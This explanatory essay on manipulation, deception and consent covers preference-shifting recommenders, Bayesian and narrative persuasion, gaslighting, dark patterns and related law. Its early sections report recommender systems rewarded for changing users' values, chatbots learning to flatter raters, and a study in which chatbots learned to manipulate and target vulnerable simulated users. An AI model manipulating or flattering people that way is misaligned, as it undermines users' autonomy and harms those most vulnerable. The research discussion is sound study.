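R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>)

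over all the steps. Here s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is what the system does, s<sub>t+1</sub> is the situation that follows, and R is the reward. The letter θ stands for the state of mind of the person judging the step. Ordinary models keep θ fixed, but here the system's own actions can change it, so the designers must choose whose judgement counts. Because θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, the model does not distinguish between deceiving someone and changing what she values.

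Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to scoring each moment by the values people hold at that moment. Suppose changing the chess player takes one evening, which is worth nothing to her. Over H evenings, leaving her alone scores 10H and changing her scores 12(H − 1), so changing her scores higher if the system plans more than six evenings ahead. In the paper's example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, which scores −100, but once it has changed him he rates each further one at 100, so the total becomes positive with the third video.

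Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives and creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to sacrifice Bob's first evening, but it will show clickbait, which pleases people now and makes them distrust its later recommendations. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Using a person's earlier values does not solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to change his mind. The system may even lead someone away from the values it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him miserable.

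Judging the system by the person's later values gives it the most freedom, since it can ignore everything the person wanted before. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can earn a better rating either by flattering the reader or by giving a better answer.

The paper compares eight objectives. One allows the system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The slot machines are worse than being left alone by the chess player's earlier values, so the system may not change what she wants. It could still help her find better opponents, provided her later self would not mind. But in Bob's case, this rule prevents the system from acting at all. The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either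 allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

The model has no direct way to represent a person's wishes about how her own values should change, which leaves out much of what Frankfurt and Christman thought important. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate the change from one state of mind to another. A person could then say she would accept a friend's attempts to interest her in gambling but not a casino's.

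It is hard to measure how much recommenders change what people want. In their earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues note that researchers can seldom measure the effects of working recommenders without the companies' permission. Andrew Guess and colleagues had Meta's cooperation for an experiment they published in 2023. For three months around the 2020 United States election, they replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Tastes may shift more easily than political attitudes, or take longer than three months to change.

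In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested the incentive on language models by training chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate the users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbots learned to recognise and target those users while behaving well with everyone else.

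## Changing how a person interprets evidence

The assumptions that a person uses to interpret evidence make up her world-model and, unlike desires, can be false. Good evidence can correct a single false belief, but if a manipulator changes a person's world-model, she may take the same evidence as confirming her mistake.

Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that a minister took a bribe, and a newspaper correctly reports that she did not. The first reader thinks newspapers are four times as likely to print this if the minister is innocent than if she is guilty. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies his starting odds by this ratio, so his odds of innocence go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Someone has taught the second reader that newspapers protect the guilty, so he thinks the report is one and a half times as likely if she is guilty. His odds of innocence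 fall to 2:3, or 40%. If two more newspapers independently report the same thing, the first reader becomes 98% sure that she is innocent, while the second thinks there is only a 23% chance.

Both readers have seen only true reports and reason correctly from their assumptions. Yet the second reader moves further from the truth with each report, even if the person who taught him to distrust newspapers left years ago.

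### A rational judge and a chosen test

An influencer can also steer someone whose assumptions are all correct. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. He must report the full result, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

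Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. If the prosecutor does not investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He gets the most convictions with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which comes to 30 of each. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60.

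No test can win the prosecutor more convictions than this. A rational person's possible beliefs after a test, weighted by how likely each is, must average to her belief before it. Otherwise, she could predict which way the test would change her mind and should have changed it already. The judge convicts only when she is at least 50% sure, so at least half of those she convicts must be guilty. Since only 30 defendants in 100 are guilty, she can convict at most 60. The prosecutor gains because he loses no convictions when the test points to innocence, as the judge would have acquitted those defendants anyway.

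Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the prosecutor as "manipulating her action", but this would not count as manipulation under most of the accounts discussed earlier. The judge knows his method and his aim, believes nothing false and makes no mistake in her reasoning. She is also no less accurate. Without an investigation, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants, and with the prosecutor's test she is right about 70 as well, 30 guilty and 40 innocent. The harm falls on the 30 innocent people she convicts. The prosecutor's conduct would count as manipulation under Klenk's account, because he chose the test for its effect and not to show the judge her reasons.

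*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* describes a related case where someone argues for a conclusion she believes, but leaves out a true fact because she thinks it would mislead her listener. This counts as rational manipulation only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The prosecutor's case differs because he leaves nothing out and the judge knows he is trying to get a conviction. His influence may still be wrong. Thomas Mitchell and a co-author argue that even rational persuasion, which philosophers often treat as harmless, can be wrong.

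If the judge misunderstands the test, the prosecutor can mislead her even by reporting its result accurately. If she thinks the test incriminates only one innocent defendant in ten, she will take an incriminating result to mean an 81% chance of guilt, when the true figure is 50%. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) restricts Bayesian persuasion to people who understand how the information they receive was generated.

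### Stories that fit the facts

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chooses the evidence but cannot change how the judge interprets it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study the opposite case, in which everyone already has the evidence and the influencer offers a way to interpret it. They call such an interpretation a model. It specifies how likely the evidence would be under each possible state of the world. The target has a default model, and adopts the influencer's model instead if

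Pr(evidence | new model) ≥ Pr(evidence | default model),

where each side also takes into account what she believed before seeing the evidence.

Their main example is an entrepreneur with five start-ups, but the same arithmetic applies to an investment fund that has had two bad years followed by three good ones. An investor's default model is that the fund has the same chance of success every year, and she considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The probability of a particular sequence of g good years and b bad years is then

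g! × b! / (g + b + 1)!

where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. For this fund it is 6 × 2 / 720, or 1/60. Her estimate of the chance that next year will be good is (g + 1) / (g + b + 2), which is 4/7, or 57%.

A salesman now tells her that everything changed after the second year. In his model, the first two years and the last three have separate chances of success. The probability of two bad years is 1/3 and the probability of three good ones is 1/4, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1/12, five times its probability under the default model. The investor therefore adopts his model, even if the fund's chance of success never changed. Her forecast rises to 80% because it now depends only on the last three years. The salesman has not misreported any year's results.

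She could protect herself by asking whether the salesman picked the turning point after seeing the results. If a change was equally likely after each of the first four years, the results are only about 2.3 times as probable as on the default model. She could also ask how often funds change. If she thinks one in ten does, she should put the chance that this one changed at about 20%, and her forecast should be 61% instead of 80%.

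Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people ask neither question. They point out that even social scientists have trouble adjusting for the fact that an explanation was chosen after looking at the data. They report that their main results hold, with some differences in detail, if people are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average several models instead of choosing one.

Even a target who asks neither question will not believe every story. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, Pat thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is good, and will invest if this rises to at least 50%. The fund had high returns last year. Pat's default model is that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns in a given year, so he thinks the fund had a 35% chance of high returns. By Bayes' rule, he now thinks there is a 43% chance that the fund is good, which is not enough for him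 to invest.

A broker could tell Pat that only good funds ever have high returns. Under that model, high returns had a probability of only 20%, compared with 35% under Pat's default model, so he rejects it. The broker does better by saying that all good funds have high returns and so do 18.75% of bad ones. This model also gives high returns a 35% probability, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt the persuader's model when it fits as well as their own. Pat now thinks there is a 57% chance that the fund is good, and he invests.

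The broker cannot raise Pat's belief any further. If a model fits the evidence at least as well as the default, the highest belief it can produce is the starting probability divided by the probability that the default gives to the evidence. Here that is 20% / 35%, or about 57%. If Pat had thought high returns were 90% likely, the limit would have been 22%. Similarly, nobody can convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James, because free throws often succeed and players like him are extremely rare.

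People are therefore easiest to persuade when the evidence is surprising under their own model. More data can make them easier to persuade, because a long, erratic history fits a simple model badly and contains more possible turning points for a persuader to use. Competition between persuaders does not necessarily bring people closer to the truth. Each persuader has to offer a story that fits the evidence better than the others, and when a story fits very well, the evidence seems unsurprising and people learn little from it.

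Schwartzstein and Sunderam see this kind of persuasion in the technology bubble of the late 1990s, when stock analysts justified high share prices by citing page views instead of conventional financial measures. But accepting someone else's model can also help. A patient who cannot interpret a test result needs a doctor to explain it, and is usually better off accepting the explanation.

In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies persuaders who offer interpretations in advance, when they neither control nor know what the target will observe. For example, a politician might say before an election that a win would prove he is popular and a loss would prove that his opponents cheated. A supporter who accepts whichever story fits the result will think him more popular either way. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge could not make this mistake, because her possible later beliefs must average out to the one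 she started with.

*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) considers a more careful target, who accepts a model only if it gives the right overall frequency for each kind of news. If the politician has to offer this target a single model covering both results, the target's beliefs must again average out to their starting point. Ispano finds that both sides can benefit if the persuader can offer a different model for each piece of news, even when the models are inconsistent.

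### Experiments with advisers and investors

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory by having pairs of people play an adviser and an investor. Each pair saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time, and that each chief executive had a constant chance of success. The adviser then told the investor when the change had happened and what the chance of success was before and after it. Investors earned more for an accurate estimate of the current chance. A third of the advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, a third if it was high and a third if it was low.

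In one version, with 180 advisers and 180 investors, the advisers knew no more than the investors, and the investors knew this. Compared with investors whose advisers wanted an accurate estimate, those whose advisers wanted a high one still gave estimates 4.0 percentage points higher, and those whose advisers wanted a low one gave estimates 5.6 points lower. In another version, the advisers knew the truth, and the effects were slightly larger, at 5.1 and 6.4 points.

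The advisers also made their stories fit the company's record. Their pay didn't depend on what they said about the old chief executive, but advisers who exaggerated the company's current chance of success tended to understate its earlier chance. For example, an adviser could move the change of chief executive to an earlier year, which credited the new one with more of the good years.

Barron and Fries tested whether stories are more persuasive when they fit the evidence better by adding a second adviser, played by a computer. The computer always gave the true current chance of success, but its account of the past fitted the company's results well in some rounds and badly in others. When the account fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human adviser's story. This is good evidence that fit matters, because the computer's claim about the current chance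 was the same either way.

In one round, the computer told the whole truth, but investors still chose the human adviser's story 49% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random. This suggests that they could not tell the true story from the adviser's, rather than that they preferred false ones.

Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors: revealing what the adviser was paid for, asking investors to interpret the results themselves first, and hiding the results from the adviser. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. Revealing the adviser's incentives helped investors whose advisers were lying. But about 30% of the stories from advisers with a reason to mislead were true, and investors may have become too suspicious of those, though the evidence for this is weak. A follow-up registered in 2025, *Narrative Persuasion 3* (AEA RCT Registry), was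 designed to test an explicit warning about the adviser's conflict of interest.

Another result comes closer to showing a change in investors' world-model. Investors gave more weight to successes and failures from the years after the date when, according to the adviser, the chief executive changed. This held even after accounting for their tendency to give recent years more weight. An investor might therefore reject the adviser's figure for the current chance of success but still divide up the past as the adviser suggested.

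The company changed every round, so the experiment does not show whether a new way of interpreting evidence lasts. In *Counteracting Narratives*, Liu and Zhang (2026) randomly assigned people to read different narratives containing the same facts, then offered them balanced arguments to read. People's attitudes moved towards the narrative they had first read, even though they knew it was slanted and randomly assigned. Barron and Fries cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that a first narrative can change beliefs persistently. In a summary, the Berlin School of Economics urges readers to examine critically the first stories they hear about a topic.

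### Gaslighting

An investor who has accepted a bad model can still check it against her own experience. Gaslighting makes that harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as making a person doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's advice. The word comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*, in which a wife notices the gas lamps dimming when her husband is secretly upstairs, and he convinces her that she is losing her mind. The philosophical literature on gaslighting is recent and includes a 2024 book by Kate Abramson.

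Suppose a wife thinks that she and her husband are each right 95% of the time. She sees a lamp dim, and he says that it did not. If she had no opinion beforehand, their reports cancel out, and she should think there is a 50% chance that it dimmed. But suppose he has convinced her that when a lamp does not dim, there is a 50% chance she will imagine that it did. Her estimate should then fall to about 9%, because she now treats what she sees as weak evidence, even though her eyesight has not changed.

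Gaslighting can sustain itself, unlike the salesman's story about the fund. If the fund does badly for the next three years, the investor has a reason to doubt the salesman. But the wife's doubts about her husband come from her own judgement, which she no longer trusts. Each time they disagree, she may conclude that she was wrong again, which gives her another reason to distrust herself. Outside evidence, such as a visitor saying that the lamps dimmed, can break this cycle, so a gaslighter has a motive to keep other people away.

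A person can lower someone's trust in her own judgement without gaslighting her. A friend who tells a drunk man that he is in no state to judge whether he can drive is asking him to rely on someone else, but the claim is true and the man can confirm it when he is sober. The husband in *Gaslight* knows that the lamps dimmed and that his wife saw it correctly. He gives her false beliefs about both the lamps and herself, so he deceives her on the traditional definition.

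He could do much the same without lying. He might point out every appointment she forgets, and never mention his own lapses, until she concludes that her memory is unusually bad. If he intends her to believe this but does not believe it himself, he is still deceiving her on the traditional definition. A husband who sincerely believed his wife's memory was failing would not be deceiving her, but he could do her just as much harm.

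### When changing a world-model is deception

A model is a set of claims about the world, so a person who accepts a false one usually forms false beliefs. If the influencer knows the model is false, he deceives her on the traditional definition. In Barron and Fries's experiment, an adviser who knew that the chief executive changed after year six, but persuaded the investor that the change came after year three, clearly deceived her. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also assume that the persuader knows the true model, so most of the successful persuasion with false models in their theory is deception. The target is deceived even though she already had all the data, because her false belief is about what the data mean.

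Cohen's distinction between false information and impaired judgement is difficult to apply here. The salesman gives the investor false information when he tells her that the fund changed after its second year. Once she accepts it, it becomes part of how she judges the fund's later results. Even on Cohen's view, the salesman deceives her about whether the fund changed, since he convinces her of a falsehood, but her later mistakes may look more like impaired judgement.

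A persuader can also use a false model to lead someone to the right conclusion. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader who wants the target to have correct beliefs may do better with a false model that fits the data closely, because a rival could replace the true model with one that fits better. Suppose a well-meaning adviser invents a turning point in a fund's past so that a client will keep an accurate forecast of its future. He is still deceiving her about the past. People who think that changing details to get the main point across is not deception may excuse him, but only if the client does not care about the past for its own sake.

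Many persuaders do not know which model is true. The advisers who had no more information than their investors could not know when the chief executive changed, and some told whichever story paid best. An adviser who tells a false story without knowing whether it is true deceives the investor on Carson's wider definition, but not on the narrower one. Carson's wider definition seems better here, because the adviser presents a guess as an explanation and chooses it for his own profit. If the guess is right, he has not deceived her about the company, though he may have deceived her about how much he knew.

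The hardest cases arise when several models fit the evidence equally well. Pat's default model and the broker's both give last year's high returns a probability of 35%, but Pat's implies that he should keep his money and the broker's implies that he should invest. Suppose the broker has no idea which is true. If he presents his model as what the returns show, he gives Pat a false belief about the strength of the evidence, even if the model later proves correct. If he says that another model fits just as well and Pat still prefers the broker's, it is hard to find any deception. The broker may still be manipulating Pat, for instance by describing his own model vividly and the other in a dull technical sentence.

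An influencer can also change how someone handles evidence without teaching her any false claim. He might praise her whenever she checks a story that favours his opponents and change the subject whenever she checks one that favours him. In time she may examine stories that favour his opponents carefully and accept those that favour him with little scrutiny. A habit, like a desire, is neither true nor false, so giving her this one is not in itself deception. But if he does it so that she will believe particular false stories, and she does, then on the traditional definition he deceives her about those stories.

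It is less clear how to classify mistakes that the manipulator never foresaw. Suppose a politician teaches a follower to distrust newspapers so that the follower will ignore reports about a bribe. Ten years later, the follower reads an accurate newspaper warning about his drinking water and dismisses it. The politician deceived him about the newspapers and the bribe, but not about the water, because the politician never intended him to believe anything about it. Still, the follower would have believed the warning if the politician had not taught him to distrust newspapers.

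## Whether agreement obtained by manipulation is consent

Consent gives someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong the person who consents. If a patient's consent to an operation is invalid, the surgeon may be committing assault even if the operation goes well. Mandava and Millum's *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (2013) lists five conditions for valid consent. The person must be capable of making her own decisions, the other party must disclose the relevant information, she must understand what she is agreeing to, her decision must be voluntary, and she must indicate that she agrees.

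Deception usually violates the disclosure and understanding conditions for valid consent. In one of Mandava and Millum's examples, Bill tells Anne that his bicycle is in perfect shape, though he knows it isn't. She pays him $100, and the brakes fail on her first ride. Anne agreed to buy a working bicycle and Bill knew he wasn't selling her one, so her consent to the sale is invalid.

Someone who exploits a bias can satisfy both of those conditions. The surgeon's patient hears a correct survival rate, and a naive gym member knows what the membership costs. Anyone who thinks these agreements are invalid must argue either that they were not voluntary or that the influencer's conduct took away the influencer's right to rely on them.

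A pre-ticked box raises a different problem, because the person may never have indicated agreement. In its original complaint against Amazon, the United States Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, defined a "negative option" as an offer in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent. A donor who overlooked the pre-ticked box for weekly donations and pressed the donate button indicated agreement only to a single donation. European Union data-protection law does not accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent.

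### How much control is too much

Medical ethicists widely believe that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about which influences are manipulative. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Faden, Beauchamp and King placed influences on a scale of control from coercion to rational persuasion, with manipulation able to fall anywhere along it. On their view, a decision is voluntary enough if nobody else substantially controls it, so only strong manipulation invalidates consent. Mandava and Millum object that this account gives no criteria for when manipulation is too strong.

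Mandava and Millum look to coercion for a criterion for when manipulation invalidates consent. A threat to splash someone's shoes with water does not invalidate her consent, but a threat to shoot her does. They suggest that a threat invalidates consent when it is strong enough that we would no longer hold the person responsible for what she does, which is roughly when she has no reasonable alternative. For example, we would not blame a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber.

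By this standard, manipulation without deception rarely invalidates consent. In a case Mandava and Millum adapt from Cialdini, a Hare Krishna member gives a passer-by a flower, then asks for a donation. She has no wish to support his group, but she feels bad about walking off with the flower, so she pays. She may know exactly what he is doing. Mandava and Millum call this motivational manipulation, because he gets her to act on a passing desire that she would reject on reflection. But she knows where the money is going and could walk away, so her consent is valid and she cannot demand the money back.

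They reach the same verdict when someone uses a trick to create a situation in which it is sensible to agree. Peter invites his friend John to an expensive restaurant and, when the bill comes, pretends to have forgotten his wallet. John would not have come if he had known Peter's plan. But by the time he pays, he understands what Peter wants and could pay his own half and leave, so Peter has treated him badly but has not robbed him.

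Mandava and Millum are mainly concerned with medical research. A doctor short of volunteers might make patients wait outside his office, then ask them to enrol while he sits behind his desk in a white coat, because patients dislike saying no to doctors. In the Gambia, some mothers told researchers they had enrolled their children in a vaccine trial because they saw other mothers joining. A recruiter who knew this could arrange for the most enthusiastic mothers to speak first. Mandava and Millum think people recruited in these ways can still give valid consent, but that recruiters should use such methods only if the study is valuable enough and they have no better way to carry it out. Merz (2023), in *A response to Al et al. Trials 2023;24:233*, attacks a similar defence of manipulative recruitment, calling it an affront to voluntariness that brings the ethics of the marketplace into research.

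The comparison with coercion has a weakness, because a robber takes away the cashier's reasonable alternatives, while most manipulators only change how the target weighs the alternatives she has. Suppose a recruiter kept a volunteer awake for two nights before asking her to join a trial. She could still refuse without penalty, but her consent would count for very little. Mandava and Millum could answer that she was no longer capable of deciding. But if the recruiter had merely waited to ask until the end of the volunteer's long shift, Mandava and Millum would have to say how tired is too tired, which is the kind of question they criticise Faden and Beauchamp for leaving open.

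### Resistibility and the influencer's conduct

Many writers on nudges hold that an acceptable nudge must be easy to resist. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, distinguishes two versions of this condition and asks whether it also works for medical consent. An influence is easy to resist in the first version if it puts little psychological pressure on the person, and in the second if resisting it takes no special skill, such as knowing how a subliminal message works. Both versions are more demanding than Mandava and Millum's test, since the passer-by with the flower had a reasonable alternative but may have found it hard to choose.

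Kiener argues that the difficulty of refusing is only a rough guide to whether consent is valid. Someone with a mortgage to pay may find it harder to refuse a million pounds for his sofa than to defy a threat to beat him up, but only the threat makes his consent to the sale invalid. In Kiener's view, validity depends on whether the influencer has deprived him of a fair opportunity to decide.

Kiener imagines a public figure named Alan, who says that everyone has a duty to volunteer for medical trials but has never volunteered himself. Carl, who runs a trial and resents the hypocrisy, secretly arranges to appear on a live television programme with Alan and asks him in front of the audience to take part. Alan sees at once what Carl is doing and, as an experienced interviewee, could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and agrees. Kiener thinks Alan's consent is invalid, although the influence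 was transparent and easy to resist, because Carl set a trap for him and broke an investigator's duty not to sabotage people's decisions.

On two theories of consent, whether consent is valid can depend more on the influencer's conduct than on how much pressure the target felt. The philosopher David Owens holds that an influence invalidates consent if it wrongs the person consenting. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that people disqualify themselves from relying on consent if they break the rules of the role in which they receive it.

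Kiener also describes a patient whose consent is valid despite an influence that was hidden, hard to resist and dependent on irrational trust. Betty has early cervical cancer but feels well, and a racial bias makes her distrust her doctor, who is black. She believes that white men from her religious community are almost never wrong. The doctor asks a nurse who fits that description to tell her only that she should take the medical evidence seriously. Betty looks at the evidence, realizes she has been stubborn and chooses surgery. The nurse got her to consider the facts, but she made the decision herself because of those facts.

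Kiener concludes that a nudge invalidates medical consent if, and only if, the professional could not justify it to the patient. A justifiable nudge must honour the patient's trust, respect her right to pursue her own idea of a good life, and assist her decision instead of controlling it. A nudge can be in her best interests and still fail these conditions. Suppose a woman refuses a vaccine because of a conspiracy theory, and a doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda might be a Russian or Chinese plot to weaken the United States. Kiener says her consent to the vaccine is valid if the question makes her see how flimsy such theories are, but invalid if she simply adopts the new theory and the doctor encourages her, however much the vaccine helps her.

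Alan's case is less clear than Kiener suggests. Carl behaved badly and deserves to be disciplined, but Mandava and Millum could agree and still accept that Alan consented. Owens's principle also needs a limit. A surgeon who insults a patient while explaining an operation wrongs him, but she hardly commits assault by then operating. It seems that only a wrong that helps produce the agreement can invalidate it. Kiener himself allows that consent obtained by Carl's methods might count as voluntary outside medicine, where people have weaker duties to one another.

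### The surgeon, the early appointment and the willing target

On Mandava and Millum's view, the surgeon who says "90% survive" obtains valid consent as long as the patient understands that the other 10% die. It is harder to say whether her influence is easy to resist, because restating the figure takes no special skill but the patient has to think of doing it. On Kiener's view, much depends on her purpose. If she wants to calm a patient who is too frightened to think, she could tell him so afterwards without giving him reason to resent it. He would have reason to resent it if she told him she had wanted to fill her operating list.

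Some patients would agree to surgery if told that 90% survive but refuse if told that 10% die. If the first wording made such a patient's consent invalid, the surgeon could not get valid consent by switching to the second, because the patient would refuse. The obvious remedy is to give both figures, although the one the surgeon says first may still influence the patient.

When the low-balled students first said yes, they had not agreed to get up early, because the callers had withheld the time. But they could have dropped out once they knew the time, so under Mandava and Millum's test the consent of those who turned up would be valid, like John's in the restaurant.

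A student may, however, have thought her first answer committed her. If it did not, she was mistaken about something relevant to her choice, and the callers benefited from her mistake. In that case her understanding was incomplete, even though she knew every fact about the experiment. Kiener's view is harsher still, because the callers were recruiting for research and, like Carl, had arranged the conversation to trap people. A car dealer who uses the same technique breaks no such duty, though he may break others.

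People can know about an influence without agreeing to it. The passer-by and Alan both saw what was happening, but neither had agreed to the method. A patient who tells his surgeon, "Put it as encouragingly as you can, or I'll lose my nerve," has agreed to the influence. Mandava and Millum object to motivational manipulation because it makes people decide less rationally without their consent, so their objection does not apply to him. The surgeon could also easily justify her wording to him. But the request must itself be valid. If she had frightened him into making it, his agreement to the encouraging words would be no more valid than his agreement to the operation.

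### Experiments with dark patterns

Experiments can show how many people agree only because of how they were asked, though they cannot settle whether that consent is valid. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested this with two large experiments that offered American consumers an identity theft protection plan. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody had to pay and the researchers explained the deception at the end.

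In the first experiment, one group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which let them accept, marked as recommended, or choose "other options". Anyone who chose the other options and still wanted to refuse had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data, then give a reason. The third group saw an aggressive version that added pages about identity theft, which people could not skip for several seconds, and a confusing final question. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator.

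| Design | Share who accepted | Share who accepted, counting people who quit as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

If the dark patterns put off nobody who would have accepted the neutral offer, then even by the more cautious figures, more than half of those who accepted under the mild design and about 70% of those who accepted under the aggressive one would otherwise have refused. A company could not tell from its customer list which customers these were.

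Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated people. This is a problem for the view that consent is invalid only if the influence was hard to resist, because the same page could produce valid consent from one customer and invalid consent from the next. The aggressive design provoked a strong backlash and the mild one did not, so a company that cares about its reputation may prefer the mild version. When Luguri and Strahilevitz used dark patterns, the price of the plan did not affect how many people accepted it, so many of those who accepted had presumably not weighed the plan against its price.

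The second experiment compared individual tactics. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it harder to refuse worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, and messages urging people to act at once did not work.

None of the three strongest tactics requires a false statement, but they affect consent in different ways. Someone who overlooks a hidden price or misreads a trick question does not understand what she is agreeing to, just as if the company had lied to her. Someone who gives up after the fourth screen may understand the offer perfectly. Since she could have clicked through one more screen, her consent would probably be valid under Mandava and Millum's test.

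Obstacles also affect people's choices outside the laboratory. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) recruited people to install a browser extension that randomly varied the cookie notices they saw on real websites. In preliminary results, people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other choices behind an extra click increased acceptance most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects.

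### Deceptive and unfair practices in American law

United States law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" commercial practices, and the FTC applies a separate test to each. Under its 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. According to the FTC's complaint against Amazon, reproduced by HackerNoon, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The unfairness test does not mention false beliefs, so the FTC can act against manipulation that deceives nobody, but only if the harm meets this test.

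The FTC sued Amazon in 2023 over its Prime subscription. The first count accused the company of unfairly charging customers without their consent. According to Fair, the FTC also accused Amazon of breaking a law that requires sellers of online subscriptions to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, obtain express informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel.

The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon repeatedly displayed "free shipping" but usually showed Prime's terms only once, in small type. It alleged that some customers joined Prime by clicking a yellow button that they expected would continue their order. To decline, they often had to find a less prominent link. To cancel, customers had to get through several screens of marketing and warnings, and some stopped early because they thought they had already finished.

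The complaint also quotes an internal memorandum that executives read in June 2019, which said "customers sign up without knowing they did". The FTC alleged that one executive then told staff to improve the process only "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon added a clear "No thanks" button to one of its sign-up pages and made the price easier to see. Subscriptions fell, and the company reversed the changes.

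Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into a jury trial (Fortune, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, which the FTC said would cover an estimated 35 million customers. It must also provide a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel the same way they joined. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, according to B99.9 FM's *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case over Prime enrollment*, and it told Axios that it had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier. The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide how many customers had really consented.

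The refunds cover customers who joined without realising it, and so had not knowingly agreed to anything, and customers who knew they were members but tried and failed to cancel. Some of the second group wrongly believed they had cancelled. Others may have given up, in which case no false belief explains why they kept paying.

Under California's privacy law, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". The law defines a dark pattern by its effect on a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, so the user need not have believed anything false. Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest a milder approach for contracts, in which agreement obtained through a dark pattern would be voidable, meaning the customer could either cancel the contract or let it stand.

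### European rules and a right against manipulation

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". This wording treats freedom and information separately, which fits the philosophical conditions for consent well, since a person who gives in to nagging may be fully informed but not choosing freely. But the rule applies only to platforms and, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), excludes practices already covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data-protection law.

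The EU's AI Act also names manipulation and deception separately. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", subject to the 2023 proposal's conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm. The ban applies only if the distortion comes from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

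The same conditions apply to deceptive and manipulative techniques, so a court would seldom need to decide which kind a chatbot had used. Deception may still be easier to prove, because the technique must impair the user's ability to make an "informed decision". A chatbot that lies about an investment clearly does this, but one that only makes the user feel guilty about leaving may not.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. It would also prohibit a list of designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to that list. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover in the most serious cross-border cases. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and its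 rules would apply a year after it became law.

An EU proposal would ban practices such as falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). Such claims are deceptive, but urgent messages were the tactic that failed in Luguri and Strahilevitz's second experiment. If that result holds more widely, rules against obstacles to refusing or cancelling would protect more people than rules against false urgency.

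The proposal would also change EU law by recognising that personal circumstances, not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. A recently bereaved customer might then qualify. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. But the Commission left out a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although its own impact assessment favoured an option that included one.

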